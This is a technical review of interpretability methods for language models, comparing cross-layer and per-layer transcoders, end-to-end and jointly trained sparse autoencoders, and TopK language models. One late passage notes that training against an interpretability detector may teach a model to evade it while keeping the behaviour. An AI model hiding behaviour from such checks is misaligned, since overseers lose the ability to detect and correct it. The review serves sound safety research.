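Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs gave shorter paths than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

They also scored how much of each graph avoids the error terms. The *completeness score* is a local measure, the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error terms, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output, traced along whole paths, that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at an error term. On one example prompt, the CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The CLT also scored higher on average over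 a larger set of prompts.

The gap in replacement scores is less impressive than it looks, because the score falls as paths get longer. If every node receives 80% of its input from non-error nodes, a two-step path keeps 0.8² = 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 0.8⁴ = 41%. Two dictionaries with nearly equal completeness can therefore have very different replacement scores just because one gives shorter paths. Shorter paths are an improvement if the extra steps were duplicates, but a CLT would also score higher if it skipped steps that the model actually performs.

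Interventions in the original model are a better test. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in turn and compared the effect on later latents with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. Some of this agreement is expected, because direct edges are almost certain to be confirmed once attention is frozen. Agreement on indirect effects, where one latent changes a second and the second changes a third, is more informative.

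Those effects were harder to predict. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the results one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially with each further layer. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosines and a smaller error one layer after the change, though in the largest dictionaries their errors accumulated slightly faster. So the CLT's clear advantage is a simpler graph, and these tests don't show that it matches the model's mechanism much better.

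### The shallow-circuit objection

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the skipped steps are a predictable result of the training objective. They built a network by hand so that they would know its true circuit. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first MLP detects the differences:

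u₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), u₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

u₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), u₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second MLP combines them:

v = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. At most one of u₁ and u₂ can be active, and likewise for u₃ and u₄, so v is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The inputs, the four intermediate values and the answer each have their own direction in the residual stream.

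Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly using eight first-layer latents and none from the second layer. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four activated on inputs where one of the pairs did not differ. The CLT had replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table whose entries write to both layers.

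A simplified version of the shortcut is easy to write down. Four latents of the form

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

cover the four combinations of signs. On a true input exactly one of them equals 1, and on a false input all are 0, so their sum is v. None of them uses u₁ to u₄. In the original network, however, the second MLP depends on those values entirely. If we hide them from it, v is 0 on every input. A graph with only direct edges from the inputs to the answer therefore predicts the wrong result for this intervention, even though its outputs are perfect.

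Per-layer transcoders can't take this shortcut, because a first-layer latent cannot write to the second MLP's output. Lange and colleagues trained one, and it learned to read the intermediate values, as the real network does.

### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

A CLT latent's sparsity penalty rises only slightly when the latent writes to an extra layer. Suppose a latent has strength 1, a decoder of length 1 at one layer, and c = 1. Its penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76. Adding a second decoder of length 1 makes the joint length √2 and raises the penalty to tanh(1.41) = 0.89, an increase of 0.13. Activating a separate latent at the second layer would instead add 0.76, about six times as much. Under a TopK rule, which counts only active latents, the extra decoder adds nothing to the count.

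One objection is that shallow circuits usually need many more units than deep ones. If the toy network checked n pairs instead of two, the two-step version would need 2n + 1 units, while the lookup table would need 2ⁿ latents just for the true inputs. For ten pairs, that is 21 versus 1,024. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many latents are active, and on a true input the table uses one latent where the two-step circuit uses eleven. Only the size of the dictionary limits the shortcut. We should therefore expect shortcuts mainly where a few input patterns cover most of the training text, such as stock phrases, and less often where a computation has to handle many new combinations.

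### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues tested two predictions of their argument. The first was that CLTs would activate more latents in early layers. They trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with matching settings, including a loss summed over all layers. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had roughly the same number in each layer.

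The second prediction was that CLT graphs would attribute outputs mostly to early layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from latents in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily across all layers. This comparison used existing dictionaries from two different groups, so differences in training may have affected the result. More importantly, a faithful CLT would produce both results if the model had many features that appear early and persist, because a CLT assigns all of a persisting feature's later writes to the layer where the feature first appears.

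In the third piece of evidence, the two methods lead to different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma 2 2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", from the MIT software licence, with "sell". The per-layer graph included late-layer latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and had much the same effect in an invented licence. The CLT graph had no equivalent latents. Its nodes connected mainly to latents in the first two layers for individual tokens, as if the model had memorised the sentence.

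The steering result is good evidence that the verb latents correspond to something the model uses. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces "sell", because adding or subtracting a direction can change an output even if the model normally produces it another way. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth here. The model may have memorised the licence, and the per-layer transcoders may have added a step.

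One reader discussing the work suggested that the licence example might only show that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the loss encourages such omissions. That is a reasonable argument for expecting more cases, but one example cannot show how common they are. The same reader asked whether the true circuit matters if a one-layer description can reproduce the toy network exactly. It matters for predicting the effect of an intervention on the intermediate values, as the example above shows, but it matters less if the goal is only to know which inputs determine the answer.

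Another reader had already tried the most obvious remedy, adding up the decoder lengths layer by layer, as crosscoders do. In CLTs for Qwen 3, this barely changed how active latents were spread over the layers. This may be because the tanh already brings a strongly active latent's penalty close to 1, so a longer decoder adds almost nothing under either formula.

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses a CLT to study how GPT-2 compares numbers, a task for which researchers had already found a circuit by other means. The CLT recovered interesting structure, but with some differences from the earlier circuit. These differences could come from the CLT or from the earlier analysis.

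### A different mechanism within one layer

Per-layer transcoders are not a safe standard either. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can replace the model's mechanism with a different one even when it covers a single layer. Olah presents the result as preliminary and low-confidence, but the example is simple enough to check by hand.

The model to be imitated computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

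yⱼ = ReLU(xⱼ) + ReLU(−xⱼ)

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learns just these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. With about 5% repetition, the transcoder added a latent that fires on p and writes all of p:

y gains p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

The outputs remain accurate, but one active latent now replaces three. The original model processes p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something the model has not. This memorisation requires both repeated data and a reward for sparsity, and becomes more likely as either increases.

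A small change to the input exposes the difference. Take λ = 2 and b = 5, so that the latent equals 1 on p. If x₁ rises by 0.1, the true y₁ rises by 0.1 and nothing else changes. The memorising latent rises by 0.2 and raises all three outputs by that amount. The table of all such sensitivities is the *Jacobian*. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's:

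‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Computing this in full would take a lot of compute, but one can estimate it by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors. The penalty removed the memorising latent, but some of the remaining latents were slightly wrong. Olah doesn't recommend an exact match in real models, because neurons that share features through superposition add small sensitivities that an explanation should leave out. A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active.

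This toy model is directly relevant to the licence example because the MIT licence appears verbatim in a vast number of software projects, and is very likely the kind of repeated data that leads a transcoder to memorise. A CLT graph that looks like pure memorisation might result from the model itself, the transcoder's extra decoders or the repetition in the transcoder's training data.

### Moving the sparsity budget between layers

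In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues examined how a CLT should divide its active latents among layers. For each token, their method pools the latents of all L layers and keeps the L × k with the highest scores, so the total is fixed but each layer's share can vary. A latent's score is its strength multiplied by the joint length of its decoder directions. They trained it on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base with 360 active latents per token and compared it with a version that keeps exactly 10 latents per layer, one that shares the budget across a batch of tokens, and the usual JumpReLU.

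| Method | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers and batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. With 10 latents in every layer, unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. This contradicts Barez and colleagues' remark that middle layers often reconstruct best. Cross-Layer TopK gave most of layers 10 to 22 between 12 and 14 latents each and the last layer fewer than one. It reconstructed 27 layers better than the version with 10 latents per layer did, and the last nine worse.

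The early layers did not fit this pattern. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents although it was easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues consider this consistent with Lange and colleagues' argument that early latents can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. The scoring rule may add to the effect, since a latent that writes to many layers tends to have a longer joint decoder and so ranks higher.

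Cross-Layer TopK is a better way to allocate a fixed budget, but the objection about shortcuts remains. Compared with the fixed version, it improves the replacement score much more than completeness, and moving latents out of the last layers could shorten paths. Neither score involves an intervention in the original model. Optimising the replacement score directly does not seem promising either. In *CLT-Forge*, which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report that this gave unstable and noisy results.

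### Vision transformers

In image models, CLTs have no consistent advantage even at reproducing outputs. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders and CLTs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP represents an image with one token for each patch and a class token that collects information about the whole image. When transcoders replaced every MLP at every token, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.4% to 70.1% with per-layer transcoders and to 68.9% with CLTs. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 61.7% to 53.9% with per-layer transcoders and to 51.1% with CLTs.

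Replacing the MLPs only at the class token left accuracy almost unchanged with either method. This is a much easier test, because the class token can still draw on intact patch tokens through attention. Replacing the MLPs at all tokens, but only in the last five layers, also reduced accuracy only slightly.

For patches, the CLT reconstructed each layer's output mostly from latents at the same layer, while for the class token it used latents from many earlier layers. So a CLT doesn't move everything to the earliest layers whenever it can. Chatzoudis and colleagues checked these contributions by deleting parts of the CLT's reconstruction of the last MLP output. On ImageNet-100, deleting the most important source layer lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four preserved it. The test shows which parts of the reconstruction matter for classification, but not that the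 model assembles its output from the same parts, because the deletions leave the model's earlier layers untouched.

### Checking a traced feature

Suppose a CLT graph has a strong edge from a latent at layer 2 straight to the output at layer 25. The model may carry one feature through all those layers, or it may use the feature to compute something else that then determines the output. Three checks help distinguish these cases.

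The first check is to trace the same prompt with per-layer transcoders, or with another method that keeps a dictionary at each layer, such as the sparse-to-sparse training of Kaneko and colleagues. If the latents on the path between layers 2 and 25 all fire on the same text, merging them was probably reasonable. If one has a different meaning, such as "Denmark" among the Copenhagen latents, the CLT may have skipped a step. Comparing the number of active latents at each layer in the two dictionaries also helps, since a CLT with almost none at a layer where the other dictionary has many may have skipped steps there.

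This check can produce candidates but cannot settle which graph is right. Per-layer transcoders can memorise too, and their sensitivities are imperfect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well the Jacobians of six transcoders for Gemma 3 models aligned with those of the MLPs they imitate. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 below a simple baseline that used the MLP's own neurons. Agreement between a CLT and per-layer transcoders is also limited evidence, because both are trained on similar data with similar rewards for sparsity.

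The second check is to remove the candidate step from the original model at a layer in between, such as layer 12, and see whether the output changes more than it does after removing a random direction of the same size. If it does, the model's output depends on something the CLT graph leaves out. If nothing changes, the step may be unimportant, or later layers may have compensated for its loss.

A more specific version tests whether a later MLP depends on an earlier one. It subtracts the earlier MLP's contribution from the later MLP's input but leaves it in the residual stream for everything else. The later MLP's output should change little if the two MLPs compute parts of one feature in parallel from the same input, and should collapse if the later MLP depends on the earlier one, as in the Boolean network. However, an MLP that only amplifies an existing feature also depends on the earlier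 one, so a collapse does not show that the later MLP computes a separate step. Lange and colleagues propose to recognise a separate step by its direction, and regard an intermediate feature nearly at right angles to the final one as unambiguous evidence. Direction alone is not enough, because a feature can turn by 90 degrees while it keeps firing on the same tokens, as the quotation feature did in the two-dimensional example. One also has to check whether the two directions respond to different inputs.

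When Ameisen and colleagues intervene on the CLT latent itself, they compute the altered MLP outputs once and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, to avoid counting the latent's effect several times. This removes any indirect effect within that range, so a test for a step at layer 12 needs a range that ends before that layer. They usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which helps to find an effect but biases the estimate of its size upward.

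The third check is to run the full replacement model on unusual inputs, such as an invented licence with a familiar list of verbs but unfamiliar wording. The local replacement model can't be used for this because its error terms make it match the original model on every new prompt. One reader proposed this test for the Boolean network, using inputs other than +1 and −1. The simplified shortcut above gives exactly the same answer as the two-step network when all four inputs are between −1 and 1, including fractions, but can differ outside that range. At a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

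A mismatch on unusual inputs shows that the replacement computes a different function there. It may have learned the wrong mechanism or seen too little similar text, so we need to compare this error with its error on ordinary prompts. A match shows less because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, comparing outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output. No input between −1 and 1 reveals the shortcut, but hiding u₁ to u₄ from the second MLP does.

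## Training or adapting a model alongside its dictionary

When a dictionary describes a model badly, researchers can improve the dictionary, or they can change the model so that a dictionary fits it better. Three procedures with similar names differ on this point:

| Procedure | What training adjusts | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | The dictionary, so that the frozen model's output survives | No |
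| Adaptation to a dictionary | The model, while the dictionary stays fixed | Yes |
| Joint training | Both at once | Yes |

An end-to-end SAE describes an existing model, whereas adaptation or joint training produces a different model, whose features the original may not have.

### End-to-end SAEs

An ordinary SAE spends latents on whatever makes up much of the vector, whether or not later layers use it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train on the model's output instead. They replace x with the reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers of the frozen model, and minimise

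KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where y is the model's original prediction, ŷ is its prediction after the replacement, and φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token to keep the cross-entropy increase to about 0.14. The end-to-end SAE needed 28. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAE more data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably help it.

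This loss does not constrain how the model arrives at the right output. With the end-to-end SAE in place, the activations at every later layer were much further from the original than with an ordinary SAE, so the model may have computed its output differently. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different features. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which also penalises the squared difference between the new and original activations at each later layer. It needed 37 active latents for a cross-entropy increase of about 0.12. Its features were similar across seeds, and the later activations stayed about as close to the original as with an ordinary SAE.

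The plain version is a poor tool for comparing layers because its features depend so much on the seed. The second version avoids that problem, but its loss doesn't penalize changes in a feature's direction.

Most of the gain in cross-entropy takes little end-to-end training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the cross-entropy increase by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, the method generally matched or beat full end-to-end training, except when only 20 latents could be active.

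### Adapting a trained model to a fixed SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the SAE fixed and fine-tune the model around it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + AB

If W is 2,000 by 2,000, it has 4 million entries, while A and B at rank 64 have 256,000 in total. Training adjusts only A and B to make the adapted model with the SAE inserted predict the same tokens as the original model without it.

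Across the layers, dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and model sizes tested, adapting the model to the SAE removed 30–55% of the increase in cross-entropy that the SAE caused. The original Gemma 2 2B has a cross-entropy of 2.48. With an ordinary SAE plus adaptation, it reached 2.57 in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours to reach the same score. For an easier target of 2.60, the times were 12 and 37 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, adaptation had a smaller speed advantage, between 2 and 10 times, and the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss.

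Karvonen found that briefly fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting the model and left the model unchanged, which weakens the case for changing the model. Combining the methods added almost nothing, which suggests that they all correct the same simple error. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights captured more than half of the gain. Chen and colleagues, who adapted the model, similarly found that adapting only the layer directly after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

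Adaptation probably trains the next layer to compensate for the SAE's errors, and may change the features little. In many of the experiments, it could not have changed them at the SAE's own layer. With JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, to keep the number of active latents the same. The SAE therefore received the same vectors as before, and each latent fired on the same tokens.

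With a TopK SAE they could adapt every layer, and in that case the features might have changed. The results on SAEBench, a set of benchmark tests for SAEs, were mostly positive. The latents became somewhat more useful for editing and classification. The best score for removing a spurious correlation by deleting latents rose from 0.448 to 0.526, and the score for classifying text with a single latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760. The latents were no easier to describe, as the language-model judge's interpretability score fell very slightly, from 0.832 to 0.830. Absorption also got very slightly worse.

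To see whether adaptation had damaged the model, Chen and colleagues ran general benchmarks with and without the SAE. These are the scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in percent:

| Model | Original | Adapted | Original with SAE | Adapted with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 68.8 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 71.3 |

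They conclude that adaptation does no harm, and most of their numbers support this. However, the 9B model's drop of 1.2 points is about twice the statistical error, so it may be real. Individual tokens also vary a lot around the averages. With the SAE inserted, adaptation made the prediction worse on 37% of tokens, so anyone studying a single prompt should check that the adapted model behaves well on it.

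In the experiment most relevant to multiple layers, Chen and colleagues inserted many SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B at once. Each layer after the first SAE then receives reconstructed activations, and the errors compound. Seven SAEs raised cross-entropy to 7.83, and adapting the model reduced it to 2.78. With fifteen SAEs, adaptation reduced it from 11.00 to 5.78. Adaptation could make circuit tracing easier because fewer paths would end in an error term, but they have not yet shown that the resulting circuits are more faithful.

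### SAE regularisation

*SAE regularisation*, a method from 2024, trains a language model and several SAEs at the same time. The SAEs read the residual stream at different depths, and their losses become part of the model's loss:

cross-entropy + (1/L) Σᵢ (λᵢ Rᵢ / ‖Xᵢ‖ + Sᵢ)

The cross-entropy term trains the model to predict text as usual. Rᵢ is the reconstruction error of SAE i, Sᵢ is its sparsity penalty, and λᵢ is its regularisation coefficient. The factor 1/L, where L is the number of layers, stops the extra terms from growing with depth. Because the model's weights also affect Rᵢ and Sᵢ, training pushes the model towards activations that a few latents can reconstruct.

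‖Xᵢ‖ is the length of the activations at that point. Without this division, the model could lower the loss just by shrinking its activations. Halving the length of every vector would cut the squared error to a quarter without improving the dictionary. It would hardly affect predictions, because the model's layers normalise the stream before using it.

Dividing the squared error by the activations' length only partly removes the incentive to shrink the activations. Suppose the squared error is 4 and the length is 10. Halving the activations, and the error with them, reduces these to 1 and 5, so the ratio still falls by half, from 0.4 to 0.2. Dividing by the squared length would cancel the effect, much as Lawson and colleagues did by dividing by the variance.

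The main experiment used a model with four layers and a width of 64 that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. To regularise the model during training, the researchers placed an SAE before and after every layer, aiming for about 10 active latents. They then discarded these SAEs and fitted new ones to both this model and one trained without regularisation. They repeated the comparison with ten pairs of models. For a given number of active latents, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions usually increased cross-entropy less in the regularised models. This improvement was least reliable at layer 3, where regularisation occasionally made the result worse. The regularised models also did better when reconstructions replaced the activations at every layer at once.

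The improvement must come from the model's weights, because the SAEs were new. The original SAEs were trained alongside the model, so their scores could not have shown this.

The regularised models also predicted Shakespeare slightly better, which is surprising for a method that adds a constraint. Both kinds of model trained for the same number of steps and passed over the small dataset several times, so the constraint may have reduced overfitting. A large model that sees most of its text once would benefit much less from this. The researchers found that predictions get worse when the coefficients are too large, but they did not search for the best range.

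The main practical drawback of joint training is that it has to start from scratch. Chen and colleagues estimate that adaptation is ten million times faster than joint training would be for Gemma 2 2B, but this overstates the speedup. Pretraining used 6 trillion tokens, 400,000 times as many as the 15 million used for adaptation. The rest of the estimate comes from training at most 3% of the parameters, but every token still has to pass through the whole model.

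### Joint training at 8 billion parameters

Researchers had trained models together with dictionaries before. *Codebook Features* rebuilds a model's hidden vectors from a few entries in a learned codebook. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), it trains on the language-modelling and reconstruction losses together. Braun and colleagues note that adequate performance required training the model as well as the codebook.

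A much larger example is Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It writes text by filling in blocks of masked tokens. After the last layer, a *concept module* splits the vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for unlabelled concepts that the model finds during training, and ε is whatever remains. The output matrix is linear, so each part's contribution to a prediction is exact. The training loss is

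prediction + λ₁ concept + λ₂ reconstruction + λ₃ independence

The concept term trains the module to detect the labelled concepts in a passage. The reconstruction term trains u to match what the true labels do not explain, and the independence term penalises information in u that is already in k. In pretraining, the last two terms update only the part of the module that computes u, so unlike SAE regularisation, they do not directly change the rest of the model.

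Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the module over three orders of magnitude of compute. They conclude that the penalty for interpretability is small and stays fixed as models scale. They acknowledge that some of this trend comes from the module's size. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling-8B, so small models start at a disadvantage that shrinks with scale.

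On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6%, about 6 points below the mean of six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. No 8-billion-parameter version without the concept module exists for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the module and how much from less training.

Steerling-8B also shows that good interpretability scores do not guarantee a useful model. Three of the four interpretability measures looked healthy during pretraining, but a late version did not steer reliably. Adding a concept's direction scored 1.07 out of 2 for bringing the concept into the text, compared with 0.91 for asking in the prompt, but only 0.97 out of 2 for text quality, compared with 1.59 for prompting. Less frequent concepts were especially hard to steer, and roughly a third never activated at any steering strength.

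Madsen and colleagues blame the lack of steering in pretraining. In a later training stage, they steered the model by adding directions and rewarded it for activating the concept and producing related words. The concept score rose to 1.25 and quality to 1.06. A controlled comparison suggests that the steering exercises mainly improved quality. With the same data, adding the exercises raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24. General benchmark scores hardly changed.

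### Do features become more stable across layers?

Whether joint training reduces direction drift is unknown, because none of these experiments measured drift between layers. The Shakespeare experiment scored the SAEs at each layer but did not match latents between layers. Chen and colleagues compared the adapted model's activations with the original's at the same layer. The four interpretability measures for Steerling-8B all concern the module after the last layer.

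There is little reason to expect SAE regularisation to keep features' directions the same across layers. Rotating all the vectors at one layer, along with that layer's SAE, leaves the reconstruction error, the sparsity penalty and the length of the activations unchanged. The extra terms in the loss are therefore the same whether a model keeps its features' directions or changes them at every layer. A single SAE shared by all layers would favour stable directions.

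Steering in Steerling-8B comes closest to a cross-layer test. Madsen and colleagues take a concept's direction from the module at the end of the model and add it to the residual stream at every layer from a chosen depth onwards, which assumes that the direction is meaningful at earlier layers too. Drift in directions across layers might explain some of the steering failures, but probably not all, because they also add the direction at the last layer, just before the module. If a concept stays inactive even then, the part of the module that detects it may not respond to the concept's own direction. An SAE has the same problem when a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. Successful steering would not show that directions are stable either, since the additions at the last few layers could be enough on their own.

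A proper test would train pairs of models from the same starting weights, one with regularisation and one without, then train new SAEs on both and match their features between neighbouring layers. It would also need the usual baseline of matching two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds, because regularisation might only make the SAEs more reproducible.

### Training on a measure of interpretability

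The main objection to joint training is that it may improve sparsity and reconstruction error without making the model easier to understand. Both are proxies for how well people can understand the model, which is harder to measure. Training on them risks an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that training pushed a layer to produce only 1,000 different vectors. A dictionary with 1,000 latents could reconstruct each vector perfectly from one latent, and every standard score would be ideal. But each vector could still represent a mix of unrelated properties. A fresh SAE would do just as well, so the fresh SAEs in the Shakespeare experiment do not rule this out. The researchers acknowledge that a latent could merge several features. They saw no sign of it when they worked with the features,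 but they did not test for it systematically.

Madsen and colleagues describe *concept leakage*, in which an activation labelled "sports" also carries information about gender because this helps prediction. Even when the effect of removing the activation is calculated exactly, its label is incomplete. To limit leakage, they often replaced the predicted activations with the true labels during pretraining, then phased this out because labels are not available when people use the model.

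One of their measures is the share of a prediction's total logit magnitude that comes from k and u together. This share is also easy to raise without any gain in understanding. If k contributes 1, u contributes 7 and ε contributes 1, the share is 8/9, even though the labelled concepts (k) supply only 1/9. Removing ε would raise the share to 100% by construction, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

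Braun and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that. This defence is reasonable when the model is frozen, but much weaker in joint training, because the model can then change to suit the measure.

Even with a frozen model, a dictionary can score well on one measure and poorly on another. Karvonen found that end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than ordinary ones on several SAEBench tests, although their cross-entropy was similar. One of these tests checks whether editing one fact about a city, such as its location, leaves other facts unchanged. Karvonen suspects that the order of the training data is partly responsible, but also suggests that these SAEs may be more faithful to a model whose features are messier than the tests assume. In *MetaSAEs* (2026), which trains SAE latents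 jointly under an extra penalty, interpretability scores improved but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

The best evidence for joint training comes from a measure that Steerling-8B was not directly trained on. A language model judged whether the words that each concept direction promotes fit the concept's label. The average score was 3.73 out of 5 at the end of pretraining, and among the smaller models it improved with scale. Later training rewarded the model for producing words related to a concept, so later scores are less independent of the training objective. Instruction tuning raised the score to 3.81, but the independence loss also rose from 1.55 to 2.86, which means that k and u overlapped more.

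The stakes are higher when people use interpretability to check whether a model is safe. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* warns that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. If training penalises whatever a detector finds, a model may learn to evade the detector and keep the behaviour. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* says that interpretability tools should serve as a held-out test of alignment. The post itself argues that research on using internals in training is a normal area of safety research that could prove very helpful, and that not investigating it would be a mistake, though its author is unsure whether anyone should use such methods on frontier models. These positions are compatible if researchers keep some tools out of training.

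An experiment could settle the disagreement by training a series of models on the same data, with increasing weight on the interpretability terms, and tracking the trained measure alongside others that played no part in training. If all the measures improved together, the objection would be much weaker. The objection would be right if sparsity and reconstruction kept improving while the other measures stalled, and the weight at which they stalled would show how heavily the interpretability terms can safely be weighted.

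The held-out measures should be tasks with a clear answer. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a team that spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve SAE metrics and learned little, then made more progress by asking what SAEs could be used for. For jointly trained models, investigators could try to find a rule planted in the training data, or predict what removing a feature will do on new text. They should have the same amount of time with an ordinary model of equal ability, since a less capable model may be easier to understand just because it does less.

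## Building sparsity into the model from the start

SAE regularisation encourages activations that a dictionary can describe, but researchers still have to train the dictionary. They have also tried to design models whose own units are the features. If this worked for the residual stream, much of the matching problem would disappear, because coordinate 500 at layer 10 and coordinate 500 at layer 11 are the same direction.

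*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the residual stream of an ordinary transformer as having no *privileged basis*, meaning that nothing makes its coordinates more meaningful than any other set of directions. If someone rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would compute essentially the same outputs, but each coordinate would hold a different mixture of features. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. An operation that acted separately on each coordinate of the stream would give the stream one too, and it would be the same basis at every layer.

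### TopK language models

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, use the TopK step from sparse autoencoders for this purpose, applying it to the stream's coordinates at the end of a layer:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) if xᵢ ≥ τₖ(x), and 0 otherwise

Here τₖ(x) is the kth largest coordinate and f is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU. In the main experiments k is 64, so a model with 2,048 coordinates keeps about 3% of them. The hidden state is meant to resemble the latents of a TopK SAE, so the step has to act on the whole stream, after the layer's output is added to the old vector that the skip connection carries past the layer.

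Layers in such a model can therefore remove coordinates from the stream as well as add to it. A coordinate that drops to 65th place is lost, and a later layer has to write it again before anything can read it.

Takahashi and colleagues found that training works much better if the model starts dense. They use

y = α f(x) + (1 − α) TopK(x)

where TopK(x) is the sparse vector defined above, and α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training. A coordinate in the top 64 always passes at full strength, while every other coordinate passes at a fraction α of its strength, so the formula gradually fades out the smaller ones. The models trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text, so the fading took the first 4 billion.

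The last two layers stay dense. In an 8-layer model with 1,024 coordinates, this lowered perplexity on held-out training text from 19.40, with TopK in every layer, to 16.13, compared with 14.67 for an ordinary model. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity got worse, rising from 44.93 to 71.23. The dense layers are also about as hard to read as in an ordinary model.

Strict sparsity accounts for little of the increase in perplexity on the held-out text. Keeping 512 of the 1,024 coordinates gave a perplexity of 15.81, and cutting from 512 to 64 added only 0.32. One candidate for the rest of the increase is f, because a ReLU prevents the stream from carrying negative values. On WikiText, however, cutting from 512 to 64 raised perplexity from 24.19 to 71.23.

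### What the entropy scores measure

Takahashi and colleagues call each coordinate of the stream a neuron and use two scores to measure how specialised it is. For *token entropy*, they calculate the share p(d) of a neuron's total activation that falls on each token d in the vocabulary, and then

−Σ p(d) log p(d)

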